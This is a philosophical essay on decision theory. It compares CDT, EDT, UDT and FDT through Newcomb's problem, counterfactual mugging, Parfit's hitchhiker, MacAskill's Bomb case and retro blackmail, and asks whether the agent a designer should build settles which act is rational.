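Many philosophers accept all these figures and still say that the rational act is to take both boxes. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes this as a case where it would be better to be irrational, because almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million, while most of those who rationally take both leave with $1,000. On this view, the designer should build an agent that takes one box, but an agent that sees the million should take both. These verdicts are compatible because the first is about which agent to build and the second is about which act is rational.

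"CDT" can refer to a criterion of rightness or to a decision procedure. The criterion, R_CDT, counts a decision as rational only when no alternative would cause a larger expected gain in value. The procedure, P_CDT, outputs only decisions that are rational by R_CDT. Someone who accepts R_CDT must judge building an agent by its effects, like any other act. Before the prediction, building an agent that runs P_CDT causes the predictor to leave the large box empty 99 times in 100, so building it would be irrational by R_CDT. This is consistent with the agent's own decisions being rational by R_CDT, because writing a program and picking up a box are separate acts with separate effects.

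Under the rival criterion, R_UDT, an action is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that produces the most expected value when an agent follows it consistently over its lifetime. R_UDT and R_CDT differ on which act is rational for the agent in front of the boxes, but both imply that the designer should build an agent that leaves the small box.

William MacAskill generalizes the point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A theory of what is right or rational has to specify whether it evaluates acts, motives, characters, dispositions, sets of rules or something else. Some theories evaluate one of these by its consequences and everything else indirectly. Rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so it can approve an act with worse results than the alternative. A "global" theory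 applies its standard directly to everything. Under global CDT, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill complains that the case for FDT shifts between evaluating different things, so it is unclear whether the theory is meant to assess acts, agents or procedures.

A related proposal divides the field into three subjects according to how much of the agent the world can react to. Action theory concerns which act is best, assuming that the world responds only to what the agent does. Policy theory concerns which policy is best when other parties, such as a predictor, may learn about the policy itself. Agent theory concerns what it is best to build, given that an agent is a program running on a particular machine in the world. CDT belongs to action theory, whose assumption fails in Newcomb's problem. I think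 this is the more informative way to separate the questions because it identifies what changes between them. It also leaves a designer more to decide than which rule to install, since the best thing to build before a flood, for example, may be a boat.

So why would anyone think that the designer's verdict counts against R_CDT? The argument needs the following steps.

1. Agents that run P_CDT earn less over their lifetimes than agents that run some other procedure.
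2. Agents should run whichever procedure earns them the most.
3. So agents should not run P_CDT.
4. If agents should not run the procedure that matches a criterion, the criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

The argument depends most on step 4, according to which a true criterion can't be *self-effacing*. A criterion is self-effacing if it implies that people shouldn't use it to make decisions. Moral philosophers mostly regard self-effacement as a weak objection to a theory. Utilitarianism, for example, could be true even if people who calculate total welfare before every act do more harm than people who follow a few firm rules.

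Defenders of R_CDT also hold that it is never rational to do what one knows will make things worse. An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box violates this principle. No criterion can satisfy both the principle and step 4, and defenders of R_CDT find the principle far more obvious. The principle is much harder to give up when the stakes are higher, as the bomb case will show.

Critics of CDT answer that the intuition is not precise enough for this use. "A rational person would not knowingly make things worse" and "knowingly making things worse is bad policy" sound about as plausible as the version about single acts, yet the procedures that R_CDT recommends installing violate both. That seems a fair reason to put less weight on the intuition, but it does not make step 4 more plausible. Someone might conclude instead that, as with voting systems, no rule has every property we would like.

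The two questions also differ in which examples count. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, notes that someone choosing a decision theory to program into an AI may dismiss a problem because the AI would never meet it. A theory of ideal instrumental rationality, which is about the best means to given ends, cannot be defended that way. Schwarz remarks that the transparent-box problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. This is a good reply to an engineer, but it doesn't help decide which act is rational.

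Barnett distinguishes the question of which agent to build from the question of which act is rational, but still holds that CDT is wrong about which act is rational in Newcomb's problem. The distinction rules out inferring what is rational directly from what we should build, but leaves open whether there is a better argument.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

A recent defence of UDT is meant to supply the better argument. It begins with three stances towards decision theory. On the *advice stance*, decision theory is advice for someone who already faces a choice. On the *design stance*, it is a search for procedures that choose well across many problems. On the *naturalist stance*, it is an attempt to understand the agents we find in the world, and a good theory explains what makes them agents.

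On the advice stance, a decision problem consists of the available acts and the agent's subjective state, which contains the agent's probabilities and utilities (and causal beliefs, if the theory needs them). The defence calls this combination a *decision-point*. The transparent-box problem is then a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and how the agent came to face a full box makes no difference.

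The design stance needs more. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem is a function, possibly with chance elements, from decision procedures to worlds. One puts a procedure into the problem and sees what happens. The problem may consult the procedure on several decision-points, but it can't read the source code. The transparent-box problem then works like this:

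1. Consult the procedure on the decision-point "the large box is full".
2. Fill the large box with probability 0.99 if the answer was to leave the small box, and with probability 0.01 if the answer was to take both.
3. Consult the procedure on the decision-point that matches what is now in the box.
4. Return the world that results, including the money.

These steps work for any procedure, but another famous problem, the smoking lesion, can't be set up for every procedure. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both, so smokers get cancer more often. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. If everyone follows CDT and enjoys smoking, they all smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking is not evidence of cancer among them. Either the statistics are false or they describe some other population. In both cases the agent has been given a wrong description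 of its own situation, and it seems unfair to fault its choice.

The two problems are equally coherent as decision-points. The defence therefore introduces a test of *calibration*, which checks whether the beliefs a problem gives a procedure match what happens when that procedure faces the problem. The test can be made exact in two ways, which favour opposite sides.

*Observation calibration* links each consultation of the agent to an observation. It requires the agent's probabilities to equal the true probabilities given that observation, whenever the observation has a nonzero chance of occurring. The transparent-box problem meets this requirement. The probability that the large box is full, given that it is full, is 1, so an agent told "the large box is full" has accurate beliefs by this standard, even when the predictor is only asking what it would do.

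*Subjective-state calibration* depends on how often a state of mind occurs across whole runs of the problem, including the hypothetical consultations. The simple version of the transparent-box problem now fails, because the predictor consults the state "the large box is certainly full" in every run. If the procedure takes both boxes, the large box is full in only 1% of runs, so the procedure's certainty is badly misplaced.

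Giving the agent a more cautious state, "the large box appears to be full", and accurate odds that it is only in the predictor's hypothetical can repair the problem. In 100 runs with an agent that leaves the small box, the predictor consults the agent 100 times and the agent faces a real full box about 99 times. If all these occasions count equally, the chance that the agent is in the hypothetical is about 50%. If it is, leaving the small box raises the chance of a million from 1% to 99%, an expected gain of about $979,000 for the real agent. If it isn't, leaving the small box costs $1,000. Weighted by the chances of the two cases, the gain is about $492,000 and the cost is about $500. Even an agent that follows CDT and updates on everything it sees should now leave the small box, provided it cares about the real agent's money.

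Subjective-state calibration therefore favours updateful theories, because it ensures that the agent knows enough to choose well after updating. The proponent of the three-way division into action, policy and agent theory gives much the same reason for taking one box, but notes that it does not apply if the predictor reads the agent's neurons directly instead of running a simulation. According to the defence, a disadvantage of this kind of calibration is that it has to assume a particular view about self-locating belief. Counting each consultation equally is one such view, and others give different odds.

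Observation calibration favours UDT. It allows a predictor to imagine an agent seeing something that never happens, without warning the agent that it may be imaginary. In such problems, the best policy can differ from the best act after updating. The defence's reason for preferring this condition is that it seems more general. Almost any change of belief can be represented as ordinary updating in a larger space of possibilities, so almost every problem calibrated in the subjective-state sense is also observation-calibrated. Translating in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors may do, although the defence leaves open that the two conditions might be equally expressive.

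If observation calibration is the right test and we judge procedures by their average performance on a problem, then leaving the small box is better. According to this defence, UDT and its rivals are therefore answers to the same question.

Not everyone will accept calibration as a requirement. David Lewis held that decision theory should also cover partly rational agents who lack full knowledge of themselves, and an adviser may well have such clients. A designer has less reason to care about such agents, since nobody builds in a flaw on purpose. But real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and updating does not guarantee that they will become calibrated. This limitation is acknowledged in the defence, where calibration is a stand-in for a proper theory of how agents learn.

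### Whose average?

I think the argument is weakest where it moves to average performance. *You're Not One "You"*, an essay on how people arguing about decision theory talk past each other, explains why with a small version of counterfactual mugging. A player receives $2 if a coin lands heads, provided a predictor expects the player to pay $1 on tails. The player's role can be split among three people, with Alice accepting the game before the toss, Bob collecting on heads and Clare paying on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves.

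Alice wants Clare to pay, because the game is then worth $0.50 in expectation to the people Alice cares about. Clare would rather keep her dollar. She need not be irrational, since she and Alice want different things. The essay suggests that a person's selves before the toss, after heads and after tails may be in the same position as these three people. We call all three selves "you" because their interests usually coincide, but these problems are designed to make those interests differ.

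Alice judges by averages over all runs. The figure of $990,010 is the expected value for someone who has not yet looked in the box, whereas for an agent who can see the million, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If the dispute is about whose point of view determines what is rational, it cannot be settled by either calculation. The essay makes the same criticism of an EDT agent who defends updating on the grounds that it maximises expected value given all the evidence.

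The criticism does not apply to the designer, who is in Alice's position and so has good reason to use her figures. It also does not refute the weaker claim in the defence, that it is useful to know whether a procedure fits into a problem at all. That is useful if we judge the procedure by its designer's preferences or by the agent's updated beliefs.

The naturalist stance is one reply to the picture of three separate people. On this view, something is an agent because its many parts and decisions serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water and a heart pumps blood to the rest of the body. If the decisions before and after looking belong to one agent, good advice should not set them against each other, as they are when an agent would pay on Sunday to stop itself from taking both boxes on Monday.

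This captures something that Alice, Bob and Clare leave out, but it is hard to turn into a rule that settles the case. The defence considers *Pareto optimality*, by which a procedure contains a conflict if some other procedure would be better for at least one of the decision-points consulted and worse for none. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, always refusing fails this test because always paying is better after either result. In the transparent-box problem, the agent that sees the million does $1,000 worse by leaving the small box, so taking both boxes passes the test if we use the agent's updated preferences.

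Another proposal in the defence starts from what the agent might turn out to care about. It divides the possible worlds into groups and requires that no group could do better without another doing worse. Putting all worlds in a single group gives ordinary UDT, while an agent with very fine groups may act as if it had updated. Such an agent can refuse to pay Omega after tails because how the coin landed partly determines its values. The defence presents this proposal as unfinished, and as it stands the principle against infighting permits both ordinary UDT agents and agents that act as if they had updated. The outcome now depends on the size of the groups, as it depended before on the choice between Alice and Clare.

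UDT also has a drawback, acknowledged in the defence. It defines an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. EDT can work from the decision-point alone, and CDT needs only causal information in addition. UDT needs a prior, which a decision problem in this sense does not supply.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent's updated beliefs may not be enough to identify the best policy. Suppose an agent knows that the coin landed tails but has kept no record of how likely that was. If the coin was fair, the best policy was to pay, but if it had a 99.9% chance of landing tails, the best policy was to refuse. The agent's updated beliefs about the result are the same in both cases. One possible remedy is to store the prior in the agent's state alongside its current beliefs. This raises the question of whether and how the stored prior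 may change, which is discussed later using a bet on a digit of pi.

### The designer has a decision theory too

So far "the designer" has meant someone who chooses before the predictor does. Suppose instead that the predictor has already studied the whole situation, including the designer, and has either filled the box or left it empty. The designer still has to finish the program and has not looked in the box.

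A designer who follows CDT assigns some probability p to the large box being full. An agent that leaves the small box when the large one is full would earn an expected p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. An agent that takes both would earn an expected p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 × p more. Nothing the designer writes can change p now, so the CDT designer builds an agent that takes both.

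A designer who follows EDT may still build an agent that leaves the small box. If the predictor foresaw what the designer would write, then writing such a program is evidence that the large box is full, and the expected payoffs are again $990,010 for this program and $11,000 for one that takes both boxes. Once the designer has looked in the large box, the choice of program is no longer evidence about its contents, and only an updateless designer would still write a program that leaves the small box.

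| Designer's theory | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before looking | After seeing the large box full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Leaves the small box | Takes both | Takes both |
| EDT | Leaves the small box | Leaves the small box | Takes both |
| UDT | Leaves the small box | Leaves the small box | Leaves the small box |

The entries show what kind of agent each designer builds. The claim that the designer would want the agent to leave the small box holds regardless of the designer's theory only in the column before the prediction. In the other columns, anyone who appeals to the designer's verdict has to say which theory the designer holds, so the disagreement about rational choice recurs as a disagreement about which theory the designer should hold.

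The same problem arises for an agent that can rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein divide their Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents into four steps. A CDT agent may modify itself at time 1 and is copied at time 2. Each copy may modify itself at time 3, and the copies play at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and the payoff will be 2 instead of 1. At time 3, it recommends no change, because one copy's modification has no effect on the other. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, but its choice can cause less after the copying.

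Soares and Fallenstein argue that, in general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t should become an agent that always does what would have been best given the causal relations as they were at t. Participants in the debate call the result *son-of-CDT*. It takes one box when the predictor examines it after t, but still takes both when the predictor examined it before t.

Critics object that son-of-CDT combines the drawbacks of both theories. It gives up the rule against knowingly making things worse, which was much of CDT's appeal, yet it still earns less than UDT when the prediction was made before the agent adopted son-of-CDT. One critic illustrates its oddness with an election in which ten people with similar minds each decide whether to vote, and voting is worthwhile only if all the others vote too. A voter who adopted son-of-CDT at 20 would supposedly count on the similarity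 that came from a summer the group later spent together, but ignore the similarity that came from a shared childhood.

A more sympathetic participant doubted that description. A CDT agent chooses its modifications by what they cause, the participant argued, and changing only myself does not cause my twin to cooperate. Son-of-CDT would then ignore all correlations of this kind instead of treating old and new ones differently. The critic replied that two son-of-CDT agents facing each other in a dilemma are both running son-of-CDT, regardless of when they separated.

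The doubt seems right to me about the election. Two people who learn the same lessons after one of them turns 20 become more alike, but her earlier resolution does not cause the other to vote. She can expect it to matter only where others copy, examine or otherwise respond to what she has become. The test is whether the modification affects the other party, and its date is only a rough guide to that.

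This also explains why CDT's advice about identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on whether the person asking is designing the agents or is one of them. A believer in R_CDT who builds both agents and wants both to do well should make them cooperate, but a believer who is one of the agents should commit to defecting.

### Blackmail that starts from old source code

Even when correctly described, son-of-CDT still does badly in the case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A wealthy AI begins as a CDT agent, and a researcher obtains its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can modify itself after the researcher gets the code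 but before the researcher decides.

The AI would do best to turn itself into an agent that never pays. The researcher could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus, so the AI would lose nothing.

CDT recommends against the change because the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, which nothing the AI does now can affect. If the researcher predicts that the AI will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the researcher predicts that the AI will refuse, the modification is unnecessary. So the AI leaves its code as it is, the researcher foresees this, and the AI loses $100 million. An AI certain of being blackmailed would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the modification, since that sum plus the ransom is $149 million, while refusing costs $150 million.

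If a programmer who follows CDT is still writing the AI's original code, that code will cause the researcher's forecast, so CDT recommends writing an agent that refuses. The programmer and the AI may want the same thing and both follow CDT, yet they disagree about whether the AI should be one that refuses, because the programmer decides before the code exists and the AI decides afterward.

Choosing policies instead of acts does not fix this by itself. If the AI chooses the policy that would have the best effects if adopted now, it still cannot influence the forecast, and it still pays. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that UDT also needs the idea underlying FDT, that an agent sets its algorithm's output and not just its own act. They also report that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about an algorithm returning an output other than its actual one.

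Schwarz suggests that agents can also be made to resist blackmail by changing what they value while leaving CDT alone. An agent proud enough to prefer losing $150 million to handing a blackmailer $100 million refuses by ordinary causal reasoning. For a programmer, this may well be the simpler solution, but it does not help an AI whose code the researcher already has. Acquiring pride is one more self-modification that cannot affect the forecast, so the AI has no reason to do it given its present values.

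## Keeping to a policy at a known cost: the hitchhiker and the bomb

When people decide today how they will act tomorrow, the designer is the agent's earlier self, who can still disagree with the later one. The best-known case is Parfit's hitchhiker, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver offers her a lift to town for $1,000, which she can get from a cash machine when they arrive. Both care only about themselves, and nobody can make her pay once she is in town. But the driver is good at reading faces, and he takes only people he believes will pay.

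Suppose the traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. If she is someone who will pay, her expected value in the desert is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If she is someone who will refuse, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The reference article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that, at this valuation, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with every payoff $1,000 lower. Paying is the better policy even if the driver does only slightly better than chance.

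In town, the traveller is safe whatever she does next, and paying would leave her $1,000 poorer, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. A CDT agent in the desert can foresee that it will refuse, so it cannot honestly promise the driver that it will pay, and it dies there.

Unlike the agent in front of the glass boxes, the traveller can act before the prediction. If she could sign an enforceable contract, or take a pill that would make her pay, CDT would recommend it, because doing so would cause the driver to rescue her. Everyone agrees that she should become someone who pays if she can, but philosophers disagree about whether she should pay once she has been rescued.

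### Is it rational to pay?

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He uses the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for herself. Acquiring a disposition is also an act, so on this theory it is rational for the traveller to become trustworthy. Paying the driver is still irrational, even though it results from a disposition that was rational to acquire.

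In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees this, realises that threats no longer work, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile the drugged man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that the beating and burning are rational too.

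David Gauthier, Parfit's opponent, holds that we should choose our dispositions by how much they benefit us, and that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. His theory of constrained maximisation tells people to keep agreements that benefit everyone, provided they can expect the others to do the same, even when breaking an agreement would gain them more. He argues that if we intended to cheat whenever it suited us, others would often notice and refuse to deal with us. On this view, it is rational for the traveller to pay, although she knows that paying is worse for her.

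Much of Parfit's reply concerns when the disposition has to be beneficial. Gauthier at first required only that the person reasonably believed, when acquiring it, that it would make their life go better. Parfit imagines two men on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other stays free by making himself disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's view implies that it is rational for the threatened man to keep the coconut and die.

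Gauthier accepted this for a time, but later said that nobody has to stick to a disposition they know has failed. On his revised view, a person has to stick to a disposition only if there is still reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit then adds to the example that ignoring threats had earlier saved the man's life. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on the revised view he still has to die for a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

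Gauthier could require the disposition to be beneficial at the moment of acting, which would answer the coconut example. But Parfit points out that being trustworthy benefits us mainly while we are negotiating, and often not when the time comes to pay. At the cash machine, the traveller's disposition has already saved her and now only costs her $1,000. Unless she is negotiating another deal there, she has no reason to pay under this version of the theory.

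Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we believed his theory, so by the self-interest theory we should believe it. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories contradict each other, so Gauthier's is false if the self-interest theory is true. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. The same objection applies to designers. It may be worth making an agent believe that paying is rational, because the belief gets it rescued, but that benefit is not evidence that the belief is true.

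In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, a person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out later. Paying is then rational because it completes the plan that got the traveller out of the desert.

According to Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. The traveller would have bound herself to pay if she could, so paying is rational for her even if she never bound herself. The theory has causal and evidential versions, which differ in how the agent evaluates the possible bindings.

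Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, criticises one defence of standard decision theory in such cases. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had suggested that if a theory leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the theory is not at fault. On this principle, the CDT traveller's death shows only how useful a contract would have been.

The excuse also applies where nobody predicts anything. In one of their examples, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses 10 units of utility. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a fixed number of pieces, she could get nearly the apple's full value and avoid the penalty.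 Meacham argues that we should reject the excuse and count such results against the theory.

Meacham also distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding": an extra option, such as signing a contract, and willpower, the ability to carry out whatever one has planned. Only the extra option helps a CDT agent. An agent that always follows CDT can't carry out a plan to pay, because at the cash machine it would have to stop following CDT. McClennen's resolute traveller therefore has a different view from a CDT agent of which acts are rational, not just more determination.

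### The bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents Bomb, a case in which keeping to a policy would do the agent extreme harm. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if taken. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never face another choice that anyone has predicted.

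The last two details rule out reputation and future dealings as reasons for taking Left. But MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on the essay shows that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it took Left, as almost anyone would. A real agent then sees a bomb only if the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. What the agent does on seeing the bomb affects nothing else, so even UDT recommends Right. The designer and the agent disagree only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing the bomb*.

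With that settled, let D be the sum in dollars that the agent would give up to avoid this death.

| Act on seeing a bomb in Left | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong | Expected cost beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, costs D | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Take Right | Bomb, costs $100 | No bomb, takes Left for nothing | Just under $100 |

Left is the better policy if D is less than about 10²⁶ dollars, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. For someone who values their life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, and it would still be the better policy if the predictor's error rate were anywhere below about 1 in 100,000. Once the agent has seen the bomb, however, taking Left costs D and taking Right costs $100.

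The calculation assumes that the designer is certain of the story. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb. For someone who values their life at $10 million, taking Left then carries an expected loss of about $10,000, and the designer should choose Right. If the chance of fraud is one in a million, the expected loss is about $10 and Left is better. Anyone who found a bomb in such a box should suspect fraud before a trillion-trillion-to-one mistake. This is a good reason to distrust one's reaction to the case, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because the designer still prefers Left at fairly ordinary levels of trust.

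FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill thinks that FDT's recommendation violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which he considers a basic constraint on decision theories. Under this constraint, an agent that knows for certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield should take the act that yields the most. The agent doesn't need expected utility, because nothing is uncertain. To the objection that no observation justifies complete certainty, MacAskill replies that whatever counts as part of one's evidence is certain, and that a similar principle would hold for near certainty.

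This is close to what defenders of CDT call "Don't Make Things Worse", the principle from the previous section that it is never rational to do what one knows will make things worse. It rules out both taking Left and paying the driver. So someone who thinks that the traveller should pay out of self-interest, but that the agent should take Right, can't appeal to either principle without adding an exception. MacAskill doesn't need an exception, since he considers both paying and taking Left irrational acts, even if they come from good dispositions.

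Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

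Another of Schwarz's cases shows that FDT can conflict even with what the agent wanted earlier. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he is glad to exist, even miserably. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. But he would never have wanted to bind himself to this. By the time he could make plans, he had already been born, and nothing he resolved could affect his father's choice. Loyalty to one's earlier plans therefore can't justify everything that FDT recommends. Only a designer choosing for both father and son would want the man to have children.

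### Does it matter how the agent got there?

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, replied to MacAskill in the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He would then judge agents by how well they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, so an agent disposed to take Left nearly always finds no bomb and pays nothing. Demski compares the agent who does find a bomb to a gambler who may be sorry to have lost but still made a good bet, because the odds were a trillion trillion to one in their favour.

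MacAskill objects to judging choices by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. They should obviously choose hummus, although avocado was better according to the prior. Demski answers that an updateless agent uses the prior to rank policies. The policy "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "take avocado regardless", so the agent also eats hummus. Demski is right, because what the person would do after discovering a taste for hummus does not affect what happens if they discover a taste for avocado, so the agreement result from the first section applies.

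The gambling comparison is less convincing. A gambler who has lost usually has no decision left to make, but the agent facing the bomb can still avoid it for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying, at no further cost. But whether that gambler has a reason to pay is the same question as in the hitchhiker's case, so the comparison can't answer it.

To test whether the long odds matter on their own, suppose there is no predictor, and a random device puts a bomb in Left once in a trillion trillion times. You see a bomb. Nobody would recommend taking Left, and the designer wouldn't either, because a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb loses nothing in all the other cases. Seeing a bomb is as improbable here as in MacAskill's version, so the improbability alone gives no reason to burn. In MacAskill's version, the designer prefers Left because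 bombs are rare only for agents who would take Left. An agent who has seen the bomb can accept this and still point out that the connection no longer helps it, since the bomb is already there.

Demski's idea of a construction does weaken a different argument. In *Functional Decision Theory*, an attack on the theory, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) claims that followers of CDT and EDT do better in Bomb than followers of FDT because they survive. This is true of those who see a bomb, but out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, only about one ever sees it, while nearly all of those who would take Right see it and pay $100. The claim compares one extremely unlucky agent with almost everyone in the other group, and it favors CDT only if we ignore how agents get into the situation.

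Schwarz does think we should ignore it. In the comments on his post, he suggests testing decision theories by their results across a wide range of problems, however they arose, and says the circumstances leading to a situation are generally irrelevant to the right choice. He concedes that he can't prove this test is better. This is the split between the design stance and the advice stance from the previous section, since Demski starts a decision problem at the prior and Schwarz starts it at the choice.

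Another reply, familiar from the transparent boxes, is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If so, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. But whether this reasoning works depends on what the agent already expects to do. Suppose that the simulation always sees a bomb, and that the agent follows CDT, cares about the real agent, and gives equal weight to every occasion when it sees a bomb. An agent who would take Left sees a bomb once per run as a simulation and once in a trillion trillion runs in reality. It can be practically certain that it is simulated, so it should take Left. An agent who would take Right sees a bomb about equally often in both roles. For that agent, taking Left has an even chance of being fatal, so it should take Right. Better updating therefore removes the conflict only for agents who were going to take Left anyway.

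Bentham's Bulldog rejects the reply altogether, because a conscious agent can rule out being an unconscious simulation, as in counterfactual mugging, and because a self-interested simulation would not care about saving someone else money. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw agrees that a selfish person would take Right, which UDT cannot recommend because UDT is incompatible with ordinary selfishness. The commenter thinks this matters for people, who may well have such values, but sees little reason to build an AI with them.

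### Taking away the promise

Many people who would never take Left still feel that the traveller should pay. A case from Bentham's Bulldog helps explain why. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to forecast whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and it wakes you only if it predicts that you would. You have now been awake for thirty years.

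This is the hitchhiker's case with a leg in place of the $1,000. If waking has value W and losing the leg has disvalue L, a policy of cutting has an expected value of 0.999 × (W − L) and a policy of not cutting has an expected value of 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W. Yet it seems absurd for someone who has been awake for decades to cut off a leg to wake up.

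Some of the difference must be due to the size of the loss. But the leg case also leaves out the driver. The traveller told him she would pay, he helped her because of that, and he will get the money. These are ordinary moral reasons to pay, and the argument from policies does not depend on them. If the feeling that she should pay disappears when nobody is owed anything, it was probably about promises and gives little support to the policy reading.

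### A commitment to one's past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, accepts that taking Left is irrational but recommends it anyway. It proposes that readers make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. The argument for making it, that it is good to be committed to whatever it is good to be committed to, is close to a tautology. The essay calls the study of exactly what the commitment covers "commitment theory" and reserves the word "rational" for ordinary decision theory. Someone who keeps the commitment acts as FDT recommends, but doesn't have to believe that she can change the past or that unreal worlds matter.

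In town, such a traveller thinks that walking away would be the rational thing to do, but pays anyway. The essay also retells Bomb, with a few hours of cleaning up glitter in place of the $100. Its narrator sees the bomb, weeps, and reaches for the other box, but finds that he cannot take it because that would betray his past self. He takes Left and dies. The author thinks that whether anyone could really go through with this is an empirical question. He also doubts that the account is the whole story, and suspects that showing Left to be the *correct* choice will require some metaphysics after all.

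The essay's account is close to Meacham's, since both imply that the agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. But Meacham's theory evaluates acts, so it implies that choosing to burn to death is rational. On the essay's account, that choice can be irrational, and the only question is whether the agent is committed to it.

It is also close to the global version of CDT that MacAskill prefers, under which having the disposition is right but acting on it is wrong. The essay argues that MacAskill's view fails in counterfactual mugging when the coin is deterministic. If the coin lands tails, it could never have landed heads, so an updateful theory then gives the heads world no weight, even when assessing dispositions. An agent that did not anticipate the game will therefore refuse to pay.

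This is correct about an agent that first considers its dispositions after learning that the coin landed tails. But an agent that considers them earlier doesn't yet know how the coin lands, and it has the same reasons as anyone else to become someone who pays. It can also adopt a general disposition to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, which covers games it has never heard of. Global CDT recommends adopting that disposition, because later predictors will respond to it. The great commitment works because people make it early and in general terms, and MacAskill can recommend that too.

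The two views differ on whether the agent in front of the bomb has a reason to take Left. MacAskill's view is that it has a disposition to take Left but no reason to act on it, while on the essay's view, loyalty to its past self is a special kind of reason to do so.

### An agent that never committed

If loyalty is the reason, it should matter whether the agent ever committed itself. Suppose a traveller fully intended to refuse to pay, but the driver misread her and took her to town. With the figures above, this happens to 1% of those who would refuse. The theories that agreed about an ordinary traveller disagree about her.

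| View | Paying, if she had resolved to pay | Paying, if she had meant to refuse and the driver misread her |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Irrational | Irrational |
| Parfit, by self-interest | Irrational, from a rational disposition | Irrational |
| Gauthier, if past benefits count | Rational | She has no such disposition to act on |
| McClennen | Rational | She has no such plan to carry out |
| Meacham | Rational | Rational |
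| FDT | Rational | Rational |
| *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* | Irrational, but she is committed | Irrational, and she is not committed |

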